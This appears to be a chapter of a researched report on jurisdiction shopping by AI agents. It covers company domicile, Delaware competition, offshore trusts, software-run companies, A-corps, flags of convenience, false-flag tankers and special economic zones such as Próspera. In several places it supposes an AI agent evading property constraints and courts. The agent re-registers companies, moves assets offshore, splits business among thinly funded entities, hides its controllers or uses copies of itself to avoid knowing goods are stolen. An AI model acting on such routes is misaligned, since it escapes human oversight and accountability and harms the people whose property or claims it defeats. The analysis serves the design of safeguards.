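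Other entrepreneurs followed the couple's example. LoPucki cites a finding that British limited companies soon made up more than a tenth of new incorporations in Germany. Founders' use of foreign law helped lead Germany to change its own, and in 2008 it created a type of company that needs only one euro of capital.

*Polbud* (2017) extended the freedom to companies that already exist. A Polish company wanted to move its registered office to Luxembourg and become a Luxembourg company, but the Polish registry would not remove it from the register until it had been liquidated. The court held that Poland could not impose this requirement, even if the company moved only its registered office and not its business. Luxembourg could decide what connection a company must have to the country. A 2019 EU directive set up a common procedure, under which the country of departure must block a move if it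 finds an abusive or fraudulent purpose.

These rights depend on a treaty that Britain has left. In 2021 a Munich court held that German law now governed a British company run from Germany and did not recognise it as a limited company. An agent that relied on a cheap foreign registration would take a similar risk, because a change in international relations could remove the benefit.

### The American race

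American states have competed for companies for more than a century, and Delaware has won. In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that the competition was a race to the bottom, because managers choose where to incorporate and a state that wants their fees has to please them in ways that hurt shareholders. According to LoPucki, these fees made up more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005.

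Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose law let managers exploit them. Such a company would have more trouble raising money and would be easier for a rival to buy, so managers had reason to choose law that protected investors. Roberta Romano supported this view in 1985 with evidence that share prices tended to rise when companies reincorporated in another state. That evidence is hard to interpret, because companies often reincorporate when they are planning something else that investors like, such as an acquisition.

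Robert Daines (2001) examined 4,481 public companies from 1981 to 1996 and found that those incorporated in Delaware were worth more, relative to their assets, than similar companies incorporated elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian (2004) found that the advantage was limited to small companies and disappeared after 1996. If Delaware law itself created the value, large companies should probably have shown the effect too.

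Studies of where companies incorporate suggest that the market is less competitive than either side assumed. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen (2003) found that about 58 per cent of American public companies were incorporated in Delaware at the end of 1999 and that most of the others had stayed in their home state. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar (2002) argued that no other state was seriously trying to win public companies. Nevada later built a business on protecting managers from lawsuits. Michal Barzuza and David Smith (2014) found that companies incorporated there were 30 to 40 per cent more likely than others to have to correct their published accounts. They thought that lax law attracted such companies, which does not mean that it made them worse.

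Almost all of this research is about whether shareholders gain or lose. Shareholders can at least sell their shares or refuse to buy them, but people the company injures have no such choice.

### Delaware, Texas and Nevada since 2024

In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, worth about $56 billion. Tesla's shareholders voted that June to move the company's incorporation from Delaware to Texas. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025. Earlier that year, Dropbox and Roblox moved their incorporation from Delaware to Nevada, and Coinbase announced a move to Texas.

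Delaware's legislature responded in March 2025 by passing SB 21. Previously, a controlling shareholder's deal with the company could be sure of lenient treatment in court only if both independent directors and independent shareholders had approved it. Now either group's approval is enough for most deals, but a controller buying out the other shareholders still needs both. The statute also narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Early in 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21 in *Rutledge v Clearway*, rejecting the argument that the legislature had unlawfully reduced the power of Delaware's business court.

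Texas competed directly by passing a law in May 2025 that lets public companies stop shareholders from suing on the company's behalf unless they own a minimum share of the stock. Companies can set that minimum as high as 3 per cent, which is a $3 billion stake in a company worth $100 billion.

About two thirds of the 500 largest American companies are still incorporated in Delaware. Far fewer companies have left than stayed, but their departures helped change the law for all Delaware companies. An agent that controlled many companies could put the same pressure on a state by moving a few of them, without lobbying anyone.

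### What domicile changes for outsiders

American courts apply the law of the place of incorporation to a company's "internal affairs", meaning the relations among the company, its directors, its officers and its shareholders. Ownership of Ann's crate is not an internal affair, so the warehouse company cannot bring the crate under law B just by moving its registration to a place where law B applies. The earlier example of the thousand crates assumed that registration decided title, which is not true for goods.

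Shares are an exception if they are located where the company is incorporated, as most of the judges in the Berlitz case thought they were. An agent that held Ann's shares and controlled the company could move the company to B and then sell her shares to an innocent buyer. Law B might give the buyer title, so Ann could lose her shares even though the sale would still break the constraint.

Domicile matters more often when someone has a claim against the company. LoPucki thinks the phrase "internal affairs" is misleading, because the law of the place of incorporation also affects creditors, employees and the public. For example, that law often determines whether a creditor can make the owners pay the company's debts (piercing the corporate veil). Delaware's Supreme Court has also held that creditors of a company near insolvency can't directly sue its directors for breach of duty.

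Suppose the agent's company carelessly lets Ann's crate burn. The company owes her 120 but has only 10, because it has paid its profits to its owner every month. If law A makes the owner of such a thinly funded company pay the rest, Ann recovers 120. If the company is registered in B, and law B protects the owner from the company's debts, she recovers only 10. Registering in B therefore saves the owner 110.

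The fire may have violated the constraint, but neither registering in B nor paying out the profits took anything of Ann's. After the fire she has a claim for money instead of a crate, and the constraint protects that claim only if the designer counted debts as property. Insolvency law lets courts reverse only some of the payments a company made before it collapsed.

### Trusts and the limits of a court's reach

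An asset protection trust can put wealth even further out of reach. Someone who fears being sued transfers assets to a trustee in a place such as the Cook Islands but remains a beneficiary. Cook Islands courts do not enforce foreign judgments against these trusts, so a creditor has to sue there and prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person set up or funded the trust to defraud that creditor.

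The defendants in *FTC v Affordable Media* (1999), Denyse and Michael Anderson, had sold investments in television advertising that turned out to be a Ponzi scheme, in which new investors' money paid the returns of earlier ones. They had put millions of dollars in commissions into such a trust in the Cook Islands. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, sued them, and a court in Nevada ordered them to bring the money back.

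The Andersons had been trustees alongside a Cook Islands company. The court's order triggered the trust's "duress" clause, under which the company removed them as trustees and refused to return the money. The Andersons then told the court they could not comply. The judge did not believe them and jailed them for contempt. The federal appeals court upheld the decision, partly because the couple were also the trust's "protectors", with the power to decide whether an event counted as duress. The appeals court suspected that they still controlled the money.

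The court could not reach the assets, so it jailed the Andersons. This only partly worked, because they spent about six months in jail without returning the money. The agency later sued in the Cook Islands and reportedly settled for about $1.2 million. The threat of jail also works only if a human who can be jailed has some control over the assets.

### Software in control of a company

LoPucki considers what happens when there is no such human. He calls a legal entity an "algorithmic entity" if software makes its decisions without human participation. The law treats software as property, so a program cannot own a building or sign a lease itself, but a program that controls a company can use the company's rights to do both. It can also hire people to do what it cannot, such as stock a vending machine or appear in court.

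*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells a 1986 story by Meir Dan-Cohen in which a manufacturer buys back all its shares, dismisses its staff and hands management to computers, yet its legal rights and duties hardly change.

The law professor Shawn Bayern thinks such companies add little danger, because a program can already do almost everything they can if one human agrees to help it. LoPucki disagrees because a human helper would usually not be completely ruthless, authorities can threaten a human with prison, and software can copy itself much faster than anyone can recruit reliable people. He expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, where these advantages matter most.

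An agent that obeys the law would not become a criminal, so that part of his warning does not apply. But his argument that governments cannot control these entities rests on four claims about company law, each describing something an agent might do legally.

He first claims that software can lawfully control most types of company. In Bayern's method, a human sets up two American limited liability companies, makes each the only member of the other, writes agreements that put a program in charge, and then withdraws. LoPucki tested whether a corporation could do without human directors by forming one in Delaware, BA 230 Corporation. Under its founding document, the corporation would have no board and another company would manage it. Delaware accepted the document and, later, an annual report that named no director.

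This shows only that a registry will process such documents, since no judge has had to decide whether the arrangement is valid. Matthew Scherer, another lawyer, argues that the statutes Bayern relied on let companies without members exist only briefly, although the pair of companies is meant to avoid that problem. Rules abroad are stricter. All eight places in LoPucki's survey required an owner from the start, and most required a human representative, though usually one whom the owner could dismiss at will. The trend since 2018, at least in America, has been towards accommodating companies run by code, and several states have changed their business law to do so.

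The claim that entities can easily migrate holds up well for registration. But LoPucki accepts that a government can seize any assets that remain in its territory, and can make foreign companies follow its rules as a condition of doing business there. A warehouse company that moves its registration to B still has its warehouses in A. Migration is a much better escape for a business that exists only online.

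### Hidden controllers and competing states

The third claim, that governments cannot tell who controls the entities they register, needs the most updating. LoPucki cites an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents.

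At that time a bill to make American companies name their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, had been before Congress for nine years, and he gave it little chance. Congress passed a version, the Corporate Transparency Act, in January 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies created in the United States. The exemption was still in place in January 2026, according to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026). Some foreign companies still have to report, so an agent that wanted to hide its owner from the federal government might do better to register in Delaware than to bring in a company from the Caribbean.

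Britain, by contrast, has had a public register of the people who control companies since 2016, and in November 2025 it began requiring those people and company directors to verify their identity. EU countries also keep registers of beneficial owners, but in 2022 the Court of Justice ended the requirement to open them to the general public.

A register of owners would not automatically expose a company run by software. A person with a genuine passport can verify her identity and then follow the software's instructions. But if the law requires the company to name a human controller, it has to admit that it has none or lie, and investigators can prosecute the lie. A World Bank study that LoPucki cites found that front men usually confess when the police confront them.

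Stock market rules already require anyone who controls more than 5 per cent of an American public company to disclose it. LoPucki concludes that an algorithmic entity would have to commit securities fraud to control such a company without revealing its nature, so a law-abiding agent could not do it.

Finally, he claims that competition between states defeats regulation, because an entity can always adopt the law of the least demanding place. He imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90 per cent likely to ban algorithmic entities. If an entity had a copy in each, on average one copy would survive. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one jurisdiction does not ban them is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With fifty jurisdictions, it is over 99 per cent.

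These figures are too high because governments copy and pressure each other, so their decisions about bans would not be independent. But the argument does not depend on many states competing. Even if Kahan and Kamar are right that only Delaware made a serious effort to win public companies, an algorithmic entity would need only one willing state. The better reply is that the state where a company does business can set conditions that apply wherever the company is registered. For example, the United States requires foreign companies to report their owners, although it no longer requires this of American companies.

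### A-corps

Arbel and colleagues propose making AI agents accountable through a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which AI systems would run but identifiable humans would have to own. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. A public registry would record its owners and the cryptographic keys that prove its identity. An AI manager could give other AI systems limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100, and anyone dealing with them could check those permissions in the registry.

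Anything an AI did with an A-corp's credentials would legally count as the A-corp's act. This would close the gap in the stolen goods example, where an agent bought from the thief through a copy of itself that didn't know the goods were stolen. If both copies acted for the same A-corp, a court could treat their knowledge as the company's.

Arbel and colleagues accept LoPucki's first claim, since software would openly run the companies they propose, but they reject companies without human owners. They respond to his claim about hidden controllers by requiring owners to disclose themselves. LoPucki thinks the threat of punishment cannot deter software, but Arbel and colleagues argue that the threat of losing money can. An AI needs resources such as computing power whatever its goals, so it has a reason to avoid conduct that would lead a court to take its A-corp's assets. This does not require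 the AI to feel fear or care about the law.

However, a court can take only what is within its reach. If an A-corp puts its money in a Cook Islands trust before anyone sues it, the human owner matters again, because a judge could order her to bring the money back, as the Nevada court ordered the Andersons to do. But if she had never controlled the trust, she might truthfully answer that she couldn't. Arbel and colleagues themselves expect some owners to be outside the court's jurisdiction or to have nothing worth taking.

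The proposal is less complete on migration and competition between states. It leaves open whether American states or the federal government would run the registry. If the states ran it, they could compete for A-corps as they do for other companies, perhaps by making it harder to pierce the corporate veil. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability but rely on veil piercing to reach owners who abuse it, so this competition could weaken that safeguard. For A-corps that operate across borders, they suggest that countries recognise each other's registrations subject to minimum standards, but they admit that international agreement will be slow.

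One proposal for dealing with AI agents that shop for a lax registry would eventually require businesses to check an agent's credentials, much as banks have to identify their customers, and would penalise businesses that did not. A bank in jurisdiction A would then have to turn away an unregistered agent from jurisdiction B. The agent could not avoid this by changing its own registration, because the duty would fall on the bank.

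An agent could still split its business among many properly registered A-corps, each with little money. Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding each one would discourage this. A registration fee of seventy dollars per company would not discourage it. A high minimum capital requirement might, but the Brydes avoided one by registering in England.

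## Ships and flags of convenience

Registration matters much more for a ship than for a company, because a company's buildings stay within reach of the local courts. A ship on the high seas is outside every state's territory, so international law gives authority over it to the state whose flag it flies, called the flag state.

A ship gets its flag and nationality from the state where its owner registers it. Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) lets each state set its own conditions for registration. Some states accept only ships owned by their own citizens or companies. Others run open registries, which accept foreign owners and which critics call flags of convenience. Shipowners turned to Panama, Liberia and Honduras after the Second World War for lower taxes and lighter regulation, according to *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’* (Cavalcanti de Mello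 Filho, 2025).

The largest registries today are all open. *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, puts the world fleet's carrying capacity at 2.5 billion deadweight tons at the start of 2026. Liberia's registry had 447 million tons of that (about 18 per cent), Panama's 350 million (14 per cent) and the Marshall Islands' 318 million (13 per cent). Most of the owners are based in other countries. Greek companies own 397 million tons, more than those of any other country, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

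### What the flag's law governs

The flag state must ensure that its ships are safe and properly crewed. It sets rules on equipment, qualifications and crew numbers, checks working conditions, and can prosecute crimes on board. International conventions set minimum standards for most of this, but flag states differ in how seriously they enforce them. Many leave inspections to classification societies, private bodies that survey ships for a fee.

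A ship's flag can also determine who owns it. German legislation applies the law of the state of registration to rights in a ship because the ship's location keeps changing. English law is less settled. In *Blue Sky One*, the High Court case on renvoi, which concerned aircraft mortgages, the judge chose the governing law by where each aircraft was rather than where it was registered. An English court might do the same with a ship in port.

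Lenders rely heavily on the flag because the usual security for a ship loan is a mortgage entered in the ship's register, which courts elsewhere generally recognise if it is valid under the flag state's law. But the order in which creditors get paid may depend on where a court sells the ship. In *The Halcyon Isle* (1980), an American shipyard had repaired a British ship on which a British bank held a mortgage, and a court in Singapore sold the ship. American law would have put the shipyard first, but the Privy Council, then Singapore's final court of appeal, applied Singapore law, which put the bank first.

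The flag might even matter for Ann's crate. If the agent sells the crate while a ship is carrying it across the high seas, the crate is in no country, and some writers would apply the law of the ship's flag.

### The price of a new flag

To change flag, an owner applies to the new registry, pays a fee, has the ship surveyed and gets a certificate showing that the old registry has deleted the ship. Most registries also charge an annual tax based on the ship's size. These sums are small compared with the value of a tanker. About 50 ageing tankers joined the Cook Islands registry in 2024 alone, but the country projected yearly revenue of only 66,000 New Zealand dollars from the registry, as Cavalcanti de Mello Filho reports. That is at most about 1,300 dollars a ship, though owners probably paid more, because a private company runs the registry.

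International law does little to deter owners from changing flags. Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea forbids a change of flag during a voyage, except on "a real transfer of ownership or change of registry", and that exception covers nearly every case in which an owner would want to change flags. One tanker, now called the *Phoenix*, has had nine names and eight flags, including those of Liberia, Gabon and landlocked Mongolia, according to The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026).

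A lender can often stop a change of flag, because a registry normally removes a mortgaged ship from its register only if the lender agrees. The owner therefore can't weaken the mortgage by moving the ship to a register whose law protects lenders less. Sailors and people whose beaches an oil spill would ruin have no such veto.

### The genuine link and the *Saiga*

Article 91 also requires a "genuine link" between the flag state and the ship, but it doesn't define the link or specify the consequences of lacking one. The phrase comes from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, which wanted flag states to control their ships effectively. Its 1956 draft made the link a condition for other states to recognise a ship's nationality. A conference in 1958 kept the link but deleted the words about recognition, and the 1982 convention kept the shorter version.

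The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) had to interpret that version in *M/V Saiga (No. 2)*. The *Saiga* was a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. According to the judgment (ITLOS, *Navire « Saiga » (No. 2)*, 1999), a Cypriot company owned the ship, a Glasgow company managed it, a Geneva company had chartered it, and its captain and crew were Ukrainian. It flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a Caribbean state.

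In October 1997 Guinean patrol boats seized the *Saiga* just outside Guinea's exclusive economic zone. Guinea unloaded nearly 5,000 tonnes of fuel and convicted the captain of smuggling. When Saint Vincent, whose flag the ship flew, sued, Guinea replied that Saint Vincent could not bring the claim. The ship's provisional registration certificate had expired in September and its permanent one dated from November, so Guinea argued that the ship had no nationality when it was seized. Guinea also said it did not have to recognise the flag, because Saint Vincent had no authority over the ship's owner or operator and so no genuine link with the ship.

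The tribunal rejected both arguments. Guinea had not shown that the registration had lapsed along with the certificate. The tribunal also held that the genuine link requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties, and does not give other states a test for challenging a registration. It relied on the 1958 deletion and on Article 94(6), under which a state that suspects poor control can report the facts to the flag state, which must investigate. The tribunal ordered Guinea to pay about $2.1 million.

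A contrary ruling would have put the nationality of much of the world's fleet in doubt. It might not have made ships safer, because an owner's nationality is a poor predictor of how well the flag state supervises the ship. Still, the decision left Article 91 with very little force. Treves, a judge of the tribunal, noted that nearly all its early cases involved ships that had changed flag at least once and had only modest ties to the flag they flew.

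Cavalcanti de Mello Filho thinks the tribunal confused the validity of a registration with the duty of other states to respect the flag state's exclusive authority. El Salvador proposed the 1958 deletion because it thought the deleted words offended national sovereignty, and no other delegation commented on them at that stage. So the deletion is weak evidence that states meant to respect every flag however badly the flag state behaved. He would let other states disregard a genuine registration if the flag state knowingly shelters ships that break international rules.

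His reading of the history is persuasive, but his proposal would have one government judge another's intentions before sending its navy to board a ship. He accepts that proof would be difficult and recommends diplomatic contact first.

### How American courts looked past the flag

American judges gave the flag less weight in claims by injured sailors. The Jones Act lets a seaman sue his employer for negligence, but it doesn't specify which foreign ships it covers. In *Lauritzen v. Larsen* (1953), Justice Jackson of the U.S. Supreme Court listed seven factors for deciding this. The court added an eighth, the owner's base of operations, in *Hellenic Lines Ltd. v. Rhoditis* (1970).

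| Factor | *Lauritzen* | *Rhoditis* |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the injury | Havana harbour | New Orleans |
| Flag | Danish | Greek |
| Seaman's nationality or home | Danish | Greek |
| Shipowner's nationality | Danish | Greek company, over 95 per cent owned by a Greek citizen living in the United States |
| Place of the employment contract | New York | Greece |
| Access to a foreign court | Available in Denmark | Available in Greece |
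| Law of the court hearing the case | American | American |
| Owner's base of operations | Not on the list | Largest office in New York |
| Law applied | Danish | American |

In *Lauritzen*, the Court applied the law of the ship's flag. Jackson held that this law must prevail unless there is some "heavy counterweight", and that Larsen's joining the ship while temporarily in New York was not one. Larsen therefore lost the damages the lower courts had awarded him.

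In *Rhoditis*, the court applied American law even though the seaman's contract chose Greek law and sent disputes to a Greek court. All the ship's income came from cargo going to or from the United States, and the court thought an owner with so much business there should not escape a duty its American competitors had to bear. To avoid that result, the owner would have had to move its offices out of the United States and find other cargo. An owner based in Piraeus with little American trade could still rely on its flag to keep American law from applying.

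*Lauritzen* claimed to derive its list from international law, but *Maritime Conflict of Laws* (2020) objects that nothing in the opinion supports this. If the test is just American, courts in other countries have no reason to follow it.

### Inspection in port

A foreign state has little power over a ship on the high seas, but it has full authority in its own ports. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU) is an agreement under which the maritime authorities of 27 countries, mostly European, inspect visiting ships and share the results. Inspectors check each ship against international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions. They apply the same standards to ships whose flag states never ratified a convention, so an owner can't escape it by choosing one of those flags.

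Inspectors choose ships using a risk score, which a computer system calculates from each ship's age, type, operator, inspection history and flag. High-risk ships normally face an inspection every five or six months, and low-risk ships every two or three years. If inspectors find a serious defect, they detain the ship until the owner fixes it. A ship with repeated detentions can lose access to every port in the region.

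Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025. About 60 per cent of them found at least one defect, and 688 (4.18 per cent) ended in detention. The detention rate was 4.03 per cent in 2024 and about 3 per cent just before the pandemic. Nineteen ships lost access to the region's ports in 2025, up from 15 the year before.

The Paris MoU also sorts flags into white, grey and black lists by comparing their detentions over three years with a standard rate of 7 per cent. For a flag with N inspections, the limits are:

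0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)).

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, and one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list. The square-root term in the limits allows for chance, which matters more when a flag has few inspections. Liberia had 6,319 inspections, so its limits were 408 and 476, and its 276 detentions put it safely on the white list.

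| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

These rates overstate how many of a flag's ships are dangerous, because inspectors focus on the risky ones. But they show that an open registry isn't necessarily a bad one. The three biggest open registries have a commercial reason to stay on the white list, since a flag on the black list brings its customers more inspections. A new flag also doesn't erase a ship's own record, because every large ship has an identification number that stays with the hull for life.

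The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that escape port inspection because they pass along its members' coasts without calling at a port. Port inspectors also have no role in deciding who owns a ship or its cargo.

### False flags and stateless ships

An owner can also claim a flag without registering the ship. Ships broadcast their identity and flag by radio, and some broadcast a false flag. Other owners buy papers from a fraudulent registry, which sells a state's nationality without that state's permission.

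The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* reports that Windward, a maritime data company, identified 22 fraudulent registries in the second quarter of 2026. PortNews' *Windward finds 22 fraudulent ship registries as false-flag fleet hits 580* puts the number at 18 for the end of 2025. Some of these registries imitate real ones, while others sell the flags of states with no international registry, such as Syria and Myanmar. One promoter offered the flag of Matthew Island, an uninhabited rock in the Pacific.

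The main customers are tankers carrying sanctioned oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela, often called the shadow fleet. Windward found 275 tankers on international routes using fraudulent registries in the second quarter, and about 90 per cent of such tankers were under Western sanctions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, listed 470 falsely flagged vessels of all types at the end of 2025 and 580 by mid-2026. The count had reached 587 by December (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*).

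A ship with a false flag has no nationality, so it loses its main protection and no flag state can object if it is boarded. Article 110 of the convention lets any state's warships board a ship they reasonably suspect of being stateless. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho says any state may then enforce its laws against the ship, though some lawyers think seizing it requires a further legal ground. European authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in the first half of 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026).

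The boardings seem to have reduced false flagging in the Russian trade. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank, counted 101 falsely flagged ships in Russia's shadow fleet in October 2025 and 45 at the end of June 2026 (*Europe's crackdown halves shadow fleet ships sailing under false flags, report says*, The Kyiv Independent). The IMO's total kept rising over the same months, but it covers every trade, including Iran's, where Windward estimates that 62 per cent of active tankers have false flags.

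CREA found that 107 tankers in the Russian trade had moved to the Russian register since January 2025, and that more than half of them had previously used at least one false flag. Barbados and Palau had removed all their sanctioned shadow fleet ships, and Panama had removed almost two thirds of its own, but owners needed only one state willing to register their tankers. Because a Russian registration is genuine, European navies can no longer board these ships for being stateless.

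A ship can lose access to ports because of its flag, even if the flag is genuine. The EU has banned most Russian-flagged ships from its ports since 2022. The ban also covers ships that left the Russian register after 24 February of that year, so they can't regain access by changing flag again. It has little effect on tankers that carry Russian oil to India or China and don't need to stop at EU ports.

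### Labels and ports in a constraint

Suppose an agent operates a ship under country A's flag and could save 200 a year by skipping repairs that A requires. If the flag determines which safety rules apply, and a new flag costs 5, the agent gains 195 in the first year by switching to the flag of country B, which doesn't require the repairs. If A instead applies its rules to every ship in its ports, the agent gains nothing by switching flags and can skip the repairs only by staying away from A. An agent that earns 1,000 a year from calling at A's ports will pay for the repairs.

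A property constraint could use the same idea by tying the governing law to a place the agent's business needs, rather than to a register. A warehouse company that depends on customers in A cannot easily do without A, wherever it is registered or ships their crates. This approach has the same weakness that the tankers exploit, because an agent that has other customers, or plans to close its business in A anyway, loses little by leaving with Ann's crate.

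## Special economic zones and territories with their own law

In a special economic zone, the host state sets different rules for one piece of its territory to attract businesses, and it sometimes lets those businesses help write the rules. A shipowner who changes flag, by contrast, chooses among laws that states have already written.

Zones therefore give an agent more laws to choose from. A zone earns money only from those who set up there, so its rules will tend to suit them. Delaware attracts companies in much the same way, but its legislators also answer to about a million residents, while some zones start with almost none.

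### The range of zones

*Special Economic Zones and Investment Facilitation* notes that special economic zones have no universal definition. It uses UNCTAD's, which covers marked-off areas where a government encourages industry through tax breaks, lighter regulation and infrastructure. Zones differ greatly in how much of the host country's law they replace.

| Kind of zone | What changes inside it | Example | Law on who owns goods there |
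|---|---|---|---|
| Customs or tax zone | Duties, taxes and some permits | Shannon, Ireland | The host country's ordinary law |
| Financial centre with its own courts | Most civil and commercial law | Dubai and Abu Dhabi | The centre's statutes and English common law |
| Zone with wide rule-making power | Most law outside crime, defence and foreign affairs | Próspera, Honduras | Rules that the zone itself adopts |

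UNCTAD's latest count, from 2019, is nearly 5,400 zones in more than 145 economies, up from about 4,000 five years earlier (*Global competition for investment prompts a surge in special economic zones*). ABRAZPE's *Special Economic Zones (SEZ)* (2026) gives more than 7,000, a figure it attributes to the UN's industrial development agency, which may define zones differently. Most zones change only the rules on customs, taxes and permits, so shipping Ann's crate to one would not change who owns it.

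The economic results of zones are "quite mixed", according to the economist Douglas Zeng. UNCTAD surveyed 114 national investment agencies for *Special Economic Zones*, and more than a third said that zones in their country were underused. Zones did better in China, where Jin Wang (2013) found that they raised foreign investment per head by about 22 per cent in the municipalities that had them. But those zones combined tax breaks, cheaper land and better protection of private property, so the finding does not show how much the legal changes contributed. Studies of investment also do not show whether people outside a zone kept their property.

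### Dubai and Abu Dhabi

In 2004 the United Arab Emirates exempted its financial free zones from federal civil and commercial law, though not from federal criminal law. The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a district of banks and law firms, has its own English-language courts and its own statutes, which the ruler of Dubai enacts. The Abu Dhabi Global Market, which opened in 2015, adopted English common law directly, along with a list of English statutes.

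A zone can therefore protect an absent owner quite well. If the agent shipped Ann's crate to the Abu Dhabi centre and sold it to an innocent buyer, the English rule that nobody can transfer title they do not have would apply, and Ann would normally keep her title. She would do worse in Italy, where the ordinary law protects the buyer.

The DIFC's Digital Assets Law took effect on 8 March 2024. Like Britain's much shorter Act of 2025, it treats a digital asset as property outside the two traditional categories, but it also defines the term. A digital asset must exist through software and data on a network, exist independently of any particular person or legal system, and be impossible to duplicate. Further rules cover who controls such an asset and how control relates to title.

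Since 2011, parties anywhere have been able to bring a civil or commercial dispute to the courts of the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) by written agreement, even if they have no office there. A 2025 statute keeps this option. Agreeing to use the courts does not by itself choose DIFC law, because the parties can name another country's law in their contract.

Creditors can enforce the DIFC courts' judgments in the rest of Dubai, so an agreement to use those courts can affect assets outside the zone. But, as with arbitration, a ruling between the agent and a buyer would not by itself defeat Ann's claim to her crate.

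A zone can also expand to include people who never applied to enter it. In 2023 the UAE cabinet extended the Abu Dhabi centre's boundary to Al Reem Island, where thousands of people already lived and worked. Their civil and commercial law changed although neither they nor their property had moved. Every connecting factor discussed so far changes because somebody moves or signs something, but here a government changed the law that applied in a place.

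### Who wrote Próspera's rules

Honduras gave its zones, known by the Spanish initials ZEDE, far wider powers. In October 2012 its Supreme Court struck down an earlier scheme for self-governing zones, which the American economist Paul Romer had promoted. According to PeaceLink's *Torna l’offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, a hostile account, Congress removed four of the judges that December and amended the constitution a month later to allow a very similar scheme. The reconstituted court upheld the new scheme in 2014.

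An American company, Honduras Próspera, applied in 2017 to create a zone on the Caribbean island of Roatán. A national committee appointed by the executive approved the charter in 2018 and named the zone's chief official. According to Honduras Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), its main filing in the later arbitration, the company and the state amended the charter in 2019, and the company then developed the zone's regulations.

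Under the charter, the company appointed four of the nine members of the zone's council. New rules needed a two-thirds majority, so none could pass without the vote of at least one company appointee. Businesses in regulated industries could pick the regulations of one of several dozen countries or propose their own for the zone to approve.

The zone also ran its own land registry. People who bought flats from the company would look there for proof of title, while residents of Crawfish Rock, the village next door, would use the national registry. The zone's registry was useful only as long as courts and officials elsewhere in Honduras accepted its entries.

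### The repeal and the 2024 ruling

Xiomara Castro became president in January 2022 after promising to abolish the zones. That April, Congress repealed the statute behind them but never finished repealing the constitutional amendment. On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously declared both the amendment and the statute unconstitutional. The judges also voted eight to seven to make the ruling retroactive, which meant the zones had never had a legal basis, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*.

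The formula for goods did not allow for retroactive changes in the law. Suppose Ann bought a flat in the zone in 2021. The zone's law governed the sale at the time, but since 2024 that law counts as never having existed. An agent that checked the law correctly in 2021 could still have relied on a rule that Honduran courts now treat as void.

The attorney general's office argues that the ruling invalidates every appointment the national committee made and every act that followed from those appointments. On a strict reading, that could include entries in the land registry. But Honduras Próspera reads the ruling's fourth point as protecting investment and property that people acquired in good faith and "in accordance with the regulations", according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). Ann's title survives if those regulations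 include the zone's own rules, but if only national law counts, she may need to show that her purchase also met its requirements.

Juan Carlos Barrientos, a constitutional lawyer, thinks ordinary protection of private property still covers the zone's investors. In El Heraldo's *Zede en Honduras* he says that Honduras has expropriated nobody and that companies could continue under the same rules as other investors. That protection would protect land and buildings better than rights that exist only because of the zone, such as its tax rates or a licence to follow foreign regulations.

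### The arbitration and the position in late 2026

In December 2022 Honduras Próspera and two related companies filed an arbitration claim against Honduras for about $10.7 billion at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. They have since cut the claim to about $1.63 billion, or roughly $150 per resident.

The companies rely partly on a guarantee that the zone's legal framework would remain stable for 50 years. One of their arguments resembles jurisdiction shopping. A trade treaty between the United States and Central America promises American investors treatment at least as good as other foreign investors receive, and the companies argue that this entitles them to the 50 years of stability that Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors in a different treaty. If they are right, an investor can claim a protection from a treaty that its own country is not part of.

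Honduras first argued that the companies should have gone to its own courts. The tribunal rejected this because Honduras had given up the requirement when it adopted the trade treaty. The tribunal added that a local claim would have been futile, since the Supreme Court had already upheld the repeal, according to Proceso Digital's *Honduras pierde primera batalla ante CIADI por demanda de Honduras Prospera Inc*. In March 2026 the tribunal also refused to decide Honduras's other objections to its jurisdiction separately from the merits. An arbitration specialist quoted in El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) expects an award in 2028.

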